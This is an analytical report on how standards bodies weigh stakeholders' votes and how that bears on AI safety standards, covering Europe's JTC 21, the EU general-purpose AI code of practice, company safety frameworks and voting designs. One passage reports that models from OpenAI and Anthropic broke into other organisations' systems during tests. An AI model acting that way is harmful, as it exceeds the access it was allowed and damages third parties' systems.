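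The United States regulates who sits on a committee more than how much each vote counts. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits organisations that write national standards, expects them to sort voters into interest categories, such as producers, users and people with a general interest. For a safety standard, no category should normally have more than a third of the seats on the voting body. For other standards, no category should have a majority. Federal policy similarly asks for openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. A 2004 law can reduce the antitrust damages a standards organisation faces if it follows these principles.

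In the testing-days example, three of the seven stakeholders (43 per cent) are developers. The body could meet the limit by leaving out one developer, so that developers held two of the six remaining seats. Under the median rule, taking the lower of the two middle ideals, the result would be 45 days whichever developer was left out.

How the body classifies stakeholders can change the result. Suppose auditor D earns most of its income from developers, and the body classifies it with them. University E is then alone in its category, so the body can seat only one stakeholder from each of the three categories. The median becomes E's ideal of 60 days, whichever developer-side member and campaign group the body chooses. Reclassifying the auditor would therefore add 15 days of testing.

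Balance also has to apply wherever the final decision is made. In the conduit case, one of the fire protection association's expert panels had approved plastic conduit before the steel producers packed the annual meeting. ANSI separately prohibits dominance, meaning the use of superior strength or representation to deny other views a fair hearing. But the organisation has to test for dominance only if an affected party claims it in writing. This saves work in ordinary cases but leaves detection to outsiders, who may not know who paid for people to attend.

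### What one body takes from another

The main checks in these procedures cover different facts about a participant, and none of them measures how strongly it cares.

| Body | What it checks | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | Reasons, and whether the group answered them | Who is behind each name; the chair's judgement |
| ISO | Which body represents each country; reasons for voting no | How a country reached its position, and why it joined the committee |
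| CEN and CENELEC | Nationality, population or fixed weight; reasons for voting no in the final vote | That each national body considered all the affected interests |
| ETSI | Membership, fees and turnover | That members vote for their own reasons |
| ANSI-accredited bodies | Affiliation and interest category | That members of different categories are independent |

Standards bodies also rely on each other's decisions. Through its fast track, ISO accepted a draft that Ecma had already approved under its own rules. In the TLS dispute, Salowey cited statements from three other standards bodies (O-RAN, IEEE 802.11 and 3GPP) in support of publishing ML-KEM on its own. Such statements can be good evidence that engineers need a document to refer to. But some of the same companies may take part in several of these bodies, so a chair who treats the statements as independent could count one company's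 preference more than once.

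## Whose preferences shape AI developers' safety standards today?

CEN and CENELEC, whose members vote by country, are also writing standards to support the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Most of the Act deals with "high-risk" systems in fields such as recruitment, education and the courts. It requires companies to manage the risks of these systems but leaves the details of adequate risk management to the standards. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules and a code of practice on how to follow them. The code affects frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, more directly than the standards do.

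These developers also write safety rules of their own, and American politicians have added an accord and a bill.

| Channel | Who may speak | Who decides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI standards | Experts whom national standards bodies appoint; four EU-funded interest groups | National standards bodies, then the European Commission | Voluntary, but a company that follows an approved standard gets the benefit of the doubt |
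| EU code of practice | Registered participants, with extra meetings for model developers | Appointed chairs, then the Commission and member states | Voluntary, but the duties behind it are not |
| Company safety frameworks | Whoever the company consults | The company | California makes large developers publish one |
| White House accord | Six companies and the president | The same | None |
| California's SB 813 | Private certifiers and the developers they assess | The certifiers, with state approval | None unless enacted |

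### Who writes Europe's AI standards?

CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in 2021. Experts, who speak for themselves or their employers, draft standards in five working groups, and national delegations then vote on the drafts. Neither organisation publishes a list of the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (January 2025) reports that the committee's secretariat did not reply when a campaign group asked for one.

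The group compiled its own list of 143 people by searching LinkedIn for mentions of the committee, then adding people whom others had named in posts and a few from conference biographies. Companies employed 54 of the people listed and consultancies employed 24, together making up 55 per cent of the list. Another 23 (16 per cent) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) came from civil society. The other 29 didn't fall into any of these groups.

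Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that the list was incomplete and that it couldn't confirm every name. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the list missed 57 of them, and the true share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39 to 68 per cent. The campaigners saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online. That seems optimistic, since a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on it, while a civil servant has little to gain.

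CEN and CENELEC did not offer a count of their own. In a later statement they pointed to the committee's website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers as signs of unusual openness. The European Commission at first conceded that industry was still in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, it cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025. According to the Commission, the questionnaire showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not give the exact shares or the response rate.

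The two results may be compatible. If the 29 unclassified people all belonged to public authorities or similar bodies, and at least seven of the 24 consultants described themselves as independent, most of the same 143 people would be from outside industry. So the dispute may partly be about how to classify consultants, which depends on who pays them. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that large companies hire consultants to join national bodies in countries where the companies have no office. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they represent.

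### One company in several delegations

The number of experts matters more in the drafting than in the votes. Each national standards body has a "mirror committee" that agrees on the country's position, and the national delegation takes that position to JTC 21. A company with offices in several countries can join several mirror committees.

One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting at which people from seven countries expressed very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen an expert from one country defend a comment by an expert from another country who worked for the same company.

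Like the recruits in the conduit vote, the seven were real people with a right to be there, and none had to lie about their country. But a chair looking for consensus might reasonably have given seven countries more weight than one employer. Speakers at JTC 21 meetings give only their name and country, and the committee's online platform records only which national body appointed each expert. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal who said what, or who the speakers work for, without permission. A chair who wanted to discount repeated opinions would therefore have to find out the speakers' employers some other way.

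Companies are also well represented in the mirror committees, with shares of 56 per cent in France, 50 per cent in the United Kingdom and 58 per cent in the Netherlands, according to Kroet, in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. Civil society had two of the 89 members in the United Kingdom. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The head of a delegation must present the national committee's agreed position, and breaking this rule would be a serious matter. But one expert explained that a delegate can support a proposal half-heartedly, or abstain in a way that makes everyone else object, though a record of the votes would not show this.

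Four organisations represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. They can speak but not vote. The EU pays for much of their work. Its grants cover all their activity on standards and average €1.37 million a year for the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC. The small-business group chairs the working group on risk management and quality management, and ETUC leads the one on inclusiveness. The environmental group mostly follows the discussions.

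The clearest test of corporate influence so far went against the large companies. According to an expert who sat on both committees, American technology firms pushed JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI that a Microsoft employee had edited, as its standard on quality management. Other experts objected that it dealt with organisations, while the Act deals with products. Its concept of risk also included risks to the company, so a firm could have balanced people's rights against its own profits. The argument delayed the work by more than a year, and the Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable. JTC 21 wrote a different one, EN 18286. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that this was the first standard under the Act that the Commission listed in the EU's Official Journal. Because it is listed, companies that follow it are presumed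 to meet the legal requirements it covers.

The Commission could see that the concept of risk in ISO/IEC 42001 differed from the Act's without knowing who had wanted the standard or why. This kind of check works when the law contains something to compare the standard with. The Act doesn't set how much bias a recruitment tool may have or how much risk to people's rights is acceptable. The Commission can check that a standard addresses these subjects, but the levels chosen still depend largely on who took part in writing it.

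### Skipping the final vote

CEN and CENELEC normally consult their members on a draft (the "enquiry"), consider the comments and then hold a final vote. JTC 21 fell far behind schedule, and in October 2025 the two organisations' technical boards approved exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN and CENELEC announced that a small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts before the working groups saw them for final comments. If members respond positively to the enquiry, a standard can now skip the final vote, and any comments are considered only for the next version.

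Suppose a draft gives outside evaluators 20 days, and a national body wants 45 but would rather have 20 than no standard. Under the normal procedure, it can vote yes in the enquiry, ask for 45 in a comment, and still vote no at the end if the committee ignores the comment. If there is no final vote, its yes in the enquiry amounts to accepting 20 days. It can vote no in the enquiry instead, but that risks further delay. Some bodies will vote yes to avoid the delay, and the result won't distinguish them from bodies that like the draft.

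The boards' shortcut of choosing experts who were already active favours organisations that can spare staff for years, and it gives more responsibility to a group that was already small. An official on one national AI committee estimated that about 20 of its members kept up with the work and at most five did any writing. The boards did have a reasonable case, because companies without a standard have to interpret the Act themselves, which is hardest for small ones, and everybody can still comment in the enquiry.

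### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so the complaint was about the Commission's supervision of them. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025 and sent the Commission 13 questions. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* points out that the EU's Court of Justice treats these standards as part of EU law, even though private bodies write them.

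In February 2026 the Commission replied that it was monitoring the work closely. Seven of its officials attended as observers, and about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But it had no official figures on which interests the experts represented and no list of their employers. It also argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is listed in the Official Journal, so the public has no special right to see drafts or minutes. It said releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards through their members.

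The campaigners had suggested applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude the companies that make AI systems and lose their expertise. That is a good argument against banning people with conflicts of interest, but a much weaker one against requiring disclosure. JTC 21 could publish every expert's employer and every consultant's clients without excluding anyone.

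Anjinho welcomed the reply but wasn't satisfied on transparency. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted that the court had ruled only on finished standards, not on whether the public should see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November Anjinho asked the Commission to act, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced, but an Ombudsman can't force an institution to comply.

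In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standards that is meant to increase transparency, help small businesses take part and cut the average time to write a standard from about six years to four, according to Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states still have to consider it. Writing standards faster may conflict with widening participation, because the October 2025 measures saved time partly by giving participants fewer chances to object.

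### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Commission's AI Office invited model developers and national authorities to help draft the code of practice, and gave everybody else a supporting role. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest, and an initial consultation drew 430 submissions. The office appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to lead the writing, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake.

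Participants commented on successive drafts, and the chairs decided what to change. They held no vote and used no formula to weigh the comments. The chairs had about as much power as a chair at the IETF, but the process lacked the IETF's chain of appeals and its principle that the group must answer every objection. As at the IETF, commenting under false names would have achieved little. A participant whose comment had no effect could not easily tell whether the chairs had rejected it or overlooked it.

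Developers also met the chairs in workshops that other stakeholders could not attend. The chairs had a good reason to consult them separately, since only a developer knows how its models work and what a test would disrupt. But developers gain if the chairs believe testing is slow and expensive. An experienced outside evaluator might have challenged such a claim there, and the chairs would have learned more from hearing both.

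The final code came out in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Signatories must generally test these models internally and also let qualified independent evaluators test them. One exception is when a developer has looked for a suitable evaluator and can't find one, in which case regulators would have to check how hard it looked.

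Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among more than two dozen companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025. Many of the others were small firms whose models were far below the threshold for the safety chapter, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of support for that chapter. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act.

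A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and must show in some other way that it meets them. Signing may therefore simply be the easier way to comply, and it doesn't indicate whether a company would have preferred a stricter or looser code. xAI's choice is more informative because it suggests that the company objected more to the rules on transparency or copyright than to those on safety.

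Signing doesn't guarantee good conduct either. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission asked both companies for information in October and was considering formal investigations, which could begin in December or January. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales. Investigators can compare what a company did with what the law requires, without having to establish what the company really wanted.

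The Commission could use an implementing act, a type of binding regulation, to apply the code across the EU, including to companies that had refused to sign it, such as Meta. Digital Policy Alert records that the Ombudsman opened a second inquiry in February 2026, partly about whether to do this. In October she closed what appears to be the same inquiry, on general-purpose models and energy use, and encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). If the Commission made the code binding, how it chose participants in 2024 would matter more, because companies and the public could no longer treat the code as an agreement among volunteers.

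Stakeholders can also reach the Commission through the advisory forum that the Act created for industry, small businesses, civil society and academics. The forum advises the Commission, which chooses its members. It met for the second time on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

### Company frameworks, an accord and a bill

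Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a document that describes which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The company decides what goes into it and can usually change it without anyone else's consent. In the testing-days example, developer A's framework would give evaluators 10 days, B's 20 and C's 30. The auditor, the university and the campaign groups would have no formal influence on these numbers.

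Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but governments have made them partly binding. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU code promised to write one and follow it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state can therefore punish a company for breaking its own rules, but the company still decides most of their content. This gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that would give evaluators 30 days might promise only 20 to avoid a violation, so a published framework may understate what the company is willing to do.

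On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press and Forbes reported that month. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. No evaluators, users or campaign groups signed. The external auditor is the most promising part, but auditors who depend on the companies for work might, like auditor D, want more testing because they charge by the day, or they might go easy on a client to keep the contract.

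The original version of California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have the attorney general approve private organisations that set safety standards and certify developers against them. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would have a legal defence if somebody sued it over an injury or property damage. The attorney general would check the certifiers, including their independence from the industry.

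The bill's supporters hoped that specialised private bodies could keep up with the technology better than legislators could. But developers could choose the most lenient certifier. Suppose one requires 10 days of outside testing, another 45 and a third 90. If all three offer the same legal defence, developer A will choose the first, and whatever the other two learned from their stakeholders won't affect how much testing it does. Any developer that wanted the least testing would then have to meet only the minimum that the attorney general accepts.

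### Pledges, endorsements and open letters

Developers also take public positions on how strict the rules should be. Anthropic had promised in its framework since 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped the promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped on their own, less careful ones would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

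Anthropic's original pledge was in one respect a weak signal, because it required little until the company had to choose between pausing and keeping up, and the company could rewrite it before then. Outsiders probably learned more when Anthropic dropped the pledge, because the company had built much of its reputation on caution and could expect criticism. The decision suggests that Anthropic valued keeping pace with its rivals more than keeping the pledge. It doesn't show why, because a company would have dropped the pledge whether it sincerely feared leaving the field to careless rivals or mainly feared losing customers.

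In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

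Everyone knew who these four people were, which settled their uniqueness and standing but not their sincerity. Amodei's position fits the reasons that Anthropic gave in February, since a company that won't pause alone may still want everyone to pause together. However, a developer might also favour a coordinated slowdown to protect its lead or, if it was behind, to catch up. Musk's three words agreeing with an essay are the weakest evidence here, because they commit him to nothing. The promise to admit evaluators is stronger, because evaluators take up staff time and may find something embarrassing. It is also the only proposal that an outsider could soon check, by asking the evaluators what access they got, provided their contracts allow them to answer.

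Even the names on an open letter may be false. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems. Anyone could add a name through an online form, and the early list included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had not signed. Somebody had also entered the name of Xi Jinping, China's president. The institute removed false names and began checking signatures before publishing them. Checking famous names is worth the effort because they persuade readers, and the people named can easily deny having signed. Checking the tens of thousands of others who signed later is much harder, and readers can learn little more from their number than from a comment count.

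Even when its signatures are verified, a letter offers one text to accept or reject, so people who want a two-month pause and people who want a ten-year one sign the same text. Those who disagree have no way to say so, so the organisers can't tell them apart from people who never saw the letter.

### Asking the public

A few companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software grouped people who voted alike, and the researchers looked for statements with support in every group, so that a majority couldn't outvote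 a minority.

The researchers turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compares a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's own. The two lists overlapped by about half. The models did about equally well at language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics. The exercise was an experiment, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had taken one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, for the model's actual constitution.

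OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank answers to questions on contested subjects, then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In *Collective alignment*, OpenAI reported that people mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some passages and postponed or rejected other changes.

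In both exercises, the organisers invited the participants, so a company or campaign group couldn't fill the panel with its own people, as it can in most of the other channels. A participant with one voice in 1,000 also had little reason to exaggerate. But the AI developer chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which to adopt. People who answer online surveys for money may also differ from people who don't, even if their ages and incomes match.

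The questions in both exercises were mostly about what a chatbot should say. Neither exercise settled how long outside evaluators should have with a model, or what they would have to find before a company delayed its release. Ordinary people may have no view on whether 20 days is enough to find a fault. They could still say how much delay they would accept to reduce the risk of a serious accident, and developers have no special expertise on that question.

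## Which procedure would suit an AI safety standard?

Developers, the people their systems affect and technical experts all have a claim to decide how long outside testing should last, for different reasons. A standards body can't use a voting rule to determine whose votes should count most.

### Whose weight should count?

Developers know how their systems work and what a longer test would disrupt, and they have to carry out whatever the standard requires. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a meeting of more than 45 specialists in open AI, describes developers as often the final link between safety policy and practice. A standard that ignored developers might be impossible to follow.

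But this is a better reason to question developers than to give them votes. Developers pay for the testing and bear only part of the harm from an accident. Suppose one more day of testing costs a developer $1 million and prevents $3 million of expected harm, of which the developer would bear $500,000. The developer will vote against the extra day even if it is honest about the facts.

The people who would bear the rest of that harm often haven't chosen the risk. A job applicant, for example, can't choose which software filters applications. Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, argue that including affected people is fairer and gives developers information they would otherwise lack. They cite a 2013 Indian law under which some acquisitions of land for private companies need the consent of 80 per cent of the affected families.

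Indian officials can list the families who live on a piece of land, but nobody knows who a future AI model will harm, so in practice somebody has to speak for those people. Bachmann and colleagues accept that advocacy groups or regulators may have to represent the public when a decision is very technical. Campaign groups F and G in the testing-days example might claim this role, but the people they would represent didn't elect them and may never have heard of them.

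The case for giving experts more weight is that they know which safety measures work. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung argue that private standards bodies let specialists identify well-tested measures, so politicians need to make fewer technical judgements. These bodies can also update a standard faster than a legislature can change a law. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that industry employees fill many of the seats and that the public has less say. Giving experts more weight might therefore unintentionally give developers more weight.

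Even fully independent experts can't settle how much risk is acceptable. An evaluator may know that 45 days of testing finds 80 per cent of serious faults and that 60 days finds 85 per cent, but no one can decide from those figures alone whether the extra five percentage points are worth a 15-day delay.

Neither wealth nor headcount measures exposure to harm, which would be a natural basis for weighting votes. Suppose an AI model puts 1,000 hospital patients at a 1 in 100 risk of serious injury, and a million casual users at a risk of one in a million. On average, ten patients and one casual user will be injured. Equal votes give the casual users, as a group, 1,000 times as much weight as the patients, and budget weights might give the patients almost none. To weight votes by exposure, a standards body would need to know the risks before running the test meant to measure them.

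### Separating facts from values

The European Union's product laws are supposed to keep political and technical decisions apart. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, gives the example of a law on boats that sets a maximum noise level in decibels. Politicians choose the limit, and standards bodies work out how to meet it. The proposed AI Act that she examined instead required an "appropriate level of accuracy" in systems that identify people from their bodies, without specifying what level was appropriate. She concluded that the Act in effect handed political decisions to standards bodies. She interviewed only a few people, but this conclusion rests mainly on the legal text.

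A standards body could divide the testing-days question in the same way. The number of serious faults evaluators would miss if they stopped after 20, 45 or 60 days is a factual question, so later evidence can show which experts were right and the body can reward them for accuracy. It can't do this when it asks how much delay is worth accepting to find those faults, because that is a question of value.

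### Paying experts for being right

Braz, Correia and Poças (2026), in *Binary Decisions in DAOs*, designed a reward scheme for small councils of experts who choose between two options. In their model, each expert has a private preference, meaning what they personally gain from each option, and beliefs about how likely each option is to succeed for the organisation. The scheme is meant to make the council's decision follow the experts' beliefs rather than their preferences.

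Each expert reports one number, positive for approving a proposal and negative for rejecting it. The council approves the proposal if the total is at least zero. As under the pivotal mechanism, an expert who changes the result owes a charge equal to the others' combined total on the opposite side. After a set period, a test that everyone agreed on in advance labels the decision a success or a failure. After a success, the council cancels the charges and pays every expert a bonus. After a failure, it doubles the charges, and every expert also pays a penalty equal to the bonus.

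In Braz and colleagues' worked example, three experts decide whether a DAO should connect to a new financial service. The bonus is 8.

| Expert | Private gain | Believed chance of success if approved | Believed chance of success if rejected | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 from approval | 75% | 50% | +12 |
| 2 | 1 from rejection | 50% | 75% | −10 |
| 3 | 1 from approval | 50% | 75% | −3 |

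Expert 1 gains 2 from approval. It also expects an average bonus of 4 if the council approves and zero if it rejects, so approval is worth 6 more to it than rejection. If expert 1 changes the result, it pays double the charge after a failure and nothing after a success. Since it puts the chance of failure at 25 per cent, it expects to pay half the charge on average. Approval is therefore worth a charge of up to 12, which is the number it reports. In general, the report is

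[private gain + 2 × bonus × (p − q)] ÷ [2 × (1 − r)],

where p and q are the believed chances of success after approval and rejection, and r is whichever of these belongs to the option the expert privately prefers. A private gain from rejection counts as negative.

The total is −1, so the council rejects the proposal. Expert 3 would have gained from approval but reports against it because the likely bonus outweighs the private gain. If the rejection later counts as a success, everyone receives 8. If it counts as a failure, expert 1 loses 8, expert 2 loses 26 and expert 3 loses 12. Experts 2 and 3 lose more because either of them could have changed the result.

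Ordinary votes, such as majority rule, carry no such penalty for a decision that fails. Quadratic voting may even take more credits from people who opposed the decision than from those who supported it. Braz and colleagues describe a supporter who spends one credit on a decisive vote for a proposal that later fails, while an opponent spends nine credits on three votes.

The bonus has to be large enough to outweigh private interests. With a bonus of 4 instead of 8, the three reports would add up to +1, and the council would approve the proposal against the balance of its members' beliefs. The bonus needs to exceed 6 in this case, but a real council wouldn't know that threshold because it can't see the private gains.

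The formula isn't always the best report for someone like expert 3, whose interests and beliefs conflict, but Braz and colleagues prove that such an expert can't gain by shifting the decision toward the option it thinks less likely to succeed. More worryingly, confident experts get more influence. If an expert is 99 per cent sure that its preferred option will succeed, its beliefs get 25 times as much weight as if it were 75 per cent sure. An overconfident expert would eventually lose money, but it could do a lot of damage first.

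The scheme also assumes that experts don't collude, and it handles only two options. It gives council members a reason to report, but they face the penalty for failure whether or not they report, so a cautious expert might prefer not to join the council.

This scheme is still only a design, but two related ideas have been tried in practice. MetaDAO uses markets to guide its decisions and measures success by the price of its own token. DAOstack let people stake tokens on the proposals they thought deserved attention. According to an analysis that Braz and colleagues cite, people used DAOstack's system to promote their own proposals, so the stakes were weak evidence of quality.

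### What would count as success?

A DAO might check whether its users' deposits have passed a target after six months. For an AI safety standard, a standards body could choose one model in ten at random and let evaluators test it for 120 days, whatever the normal limit. Experts would predict beforehand how often the evaluators would find a serious fault after day 45. Everyone would have to agree in advance on what counts as a serious fault, and the developers would have to accept the extra testing, but the body would learn what a shorter test misses.

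This works for faults that turn up fairly often. Suppose instead that shortening the test raises the chance of a catastrophe in the following year from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. There will almost certainly be no catastrophe that year under either limit, so either decision would count as a success under the agreed test. Under Braz and colleagues' formula, an expert who privately gains $10,000 from the shorter test would still support it unless the bonus were more than $5 million. If a catastrophe did happen, the body might not be able to collect the penalties, and they would be tiny compared with the damage.

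The body could use near misses instead, which are more common. But developers often see these first, and experts who worked for a developer would have a reason not to report them if doing so cost the experts money. The body could also pay experts for agreeing with each other. Braz and colleagues note that this gives weaker incentives for honesty, and it could reward a mistake that all the experts share. For rare catastrophes, the body would probably have to judge the experts' reasons, as an IETF chair does, with no later result to check them against.

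### Two chambers

To settle the question of value, the body could put the three developers in one chamber and the other four stakeholders in another. It would then adopt the highest number of days that a majority of each chamber asks for.

| Chamber | Ideal days | Needed for a majority | Highest number with a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 10, 20, 30 | 2 of 3 | 20 |
| Others | 45, 60, 90, 120 | 3 of 4 | 60 |

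Both chambers support at least 20 days, so the standard becomes 20. If preferences are single-peaked, nobody gains by misreporting. Developer A can't lower the result by asking for less than 10 days, and the stakeholders who want more than 20 can't raise it by asking for more than their ideal.

Adding clones of campaign group G doesn't change the result. Ten of them would raise the second chamber's number from 60 days to 120, but the developers' 20 would still set the standard. A single shell company of developer A would change the result, because only two of the four members of A's chamber would then want 20 days or more. That isn't a majority, so the standard would return to 10 days. If half the members were enough, A would need two shell companies.

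Chambers therefore stop one side from outvoting the other by adding names, but they don't stop a member from packing its own chamber. A small chamber is especially easy to pack. By comparison, A would need five shell companies to get 10 days in a single body that also required a strict majority.

Each chamber can also block changes, so the result depends heavily on the existing standard. If that were 120 days, the chambers would agree to reduce it only to 90, because three of the second chamber's four members want 90 days or fewer but only two want 60 or fewer. Any existing standard from 20 to 90 days would stay in place, since no change would have a majority in both chambers.

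The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates internet domain names, has for years had a policy council with two houses. Its board backed the arrangement in August 2008, according to ICANN. Companies that run or sell domain names under contract with ICANN hold six of the seven votes in one house, and business and non-commercial users hold 12 of the 13 in the other. An appointee holds the remaining vote in each house.

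ICANN's *GNSO Council Voting Results Table* shows that most decisions need more than half of each house, which means four votes in the contracted companies' house and seven in the other. New obligations on those companies need two thirds of both houses, or three quarters of one and more than half of the other. Any four members of the companies' house can therefore block a new obligation. A CircleID opinion article (2009) complained that this system gave the regulated companies half the voting power and had led to policies that the public opposed. The same complaint would apply to developer A and its allies in the example.

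The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies wood from responsibly managed forests, has separate chambers for economic, social and environmental interests. According to FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025*, a motion needs a simple majority in each chamber and two thirds of the votes overall. More than half of each chamber's voting power must also be present, so one chamber can prevent a decision by staying away.

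Each FSC chamber divides its votes equally between members from richer and poorer countries. According to FSC US, individuals share 10 per cent of the votes within each half and organisations share 90 per cent. The individuals in one half therefore have a sixtieth of all FSC votes between them, however many join. This cap is a simple defence against false individuals, but not against false organisations.

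A member's chamber doesn't reliably predict how the member will vote. At an FSC assembly in Bali, members voted on whether to allow certification of some plantations that had replaced natural forest between 1994 and 2020. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* reports that some campaigners fought the motion, but it won large majorities in all three chambers, and many environmental groups were keener on it than members of the economic chamber. We can't tell from the votes alone whether the environmental members had good reasons that the campaigners rejected or the chamber represented environmental interests poorly.

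Stakeholders can also dispute which groups get a chamber. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* for 2025 lists a proposal to add a fourth chamber, for Indigenous peoples. An AI standards body would face similar demands from workers, artists or countries that develop few AI models, and every new chamber with a veto would make the existing standard harder to change.

### Comparing the rules

The table compares the main rules, with the number of testing days that each one produces if nobody cheats.

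| Rule and result | Who uses it | What the body must verify | Cheapest manipulation | Whom it favours | Does intensity count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes: 45 days | ISO, with one vote per country | That voters are separate and independent | Registering extra organisations | The side with more organisations | No |
| Budget weights: 10 days | Most DAOs, using tokens; ETSI, using turnover | Balances or accounts | Borrowing tokens or buying votes | The richest stakeholder | No |
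| Square-root weights: 20 days | Mainly a proposal for DAOs | Balances, and who owns each account | Splitting a balance among three companies | Smaller holders, unless large ones split | No |
| Two chambers: 20 days | ICANN; FSC, with three | Independence, and the right chamber for each member | One shell company in the developers' chamber | Whoever prefers the status quo | No |
| Rough consensus: 45 or 10 days | IETF | Whether the group has answered each objection | Many plausible technical objections | People with time and expertise, and the chair | Only if objectors give reasons |

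None of these rules measures how much stakeholders care. A body that sets several parts of a testing standard at once could add quadratic voting within each chamber, giving voters equal budgets of credits.

A two-chamber vote looks best where the main danger is large numbers of false supporters from outside the industry. Equal voting is better if the body can check who owns each organisation, because it gives developers no veto. Rough consensus suits the factual part of the decision, since a good argument about what evaluators miss shouldn't count for less because only one person makes it.

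### Disclosing funding and affiliation

All the rules except budget weighting work better if the body knows who controls each participant. ICANN's bylaws allow no more than one officer, director or employee of any one organisation on the policy council, and count subsidiaries and affiliates as part of the same organisation (ICANN, 2018). In the example, a similar limit on membership would stop developer A from adding a shell company if the body knew that A owned it.

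The body would need to ask each participant who owns it, who its main funders are and who pays for its place on the committee. Asking only about ownership could miss a link between campaign groups F and G, which may share a funder without sharing an owner. Participants could lie, but funding, unlike preferences, leaves records that could expose a lie, and the body could expel anyone it caught.

In the example, disclosure would change the standard less under two chambers than under equal votes. If auditor D turned out to earn most of its income from developers, the body could move it to the developers' chamber. The standard would stay at 20 days, and A would then need two shell companies to lower it to 10. Counting F and G as one member would also leave the standard at 20 days, whereas with equal votes in a single body it would lower the standard from 45 days to 30.

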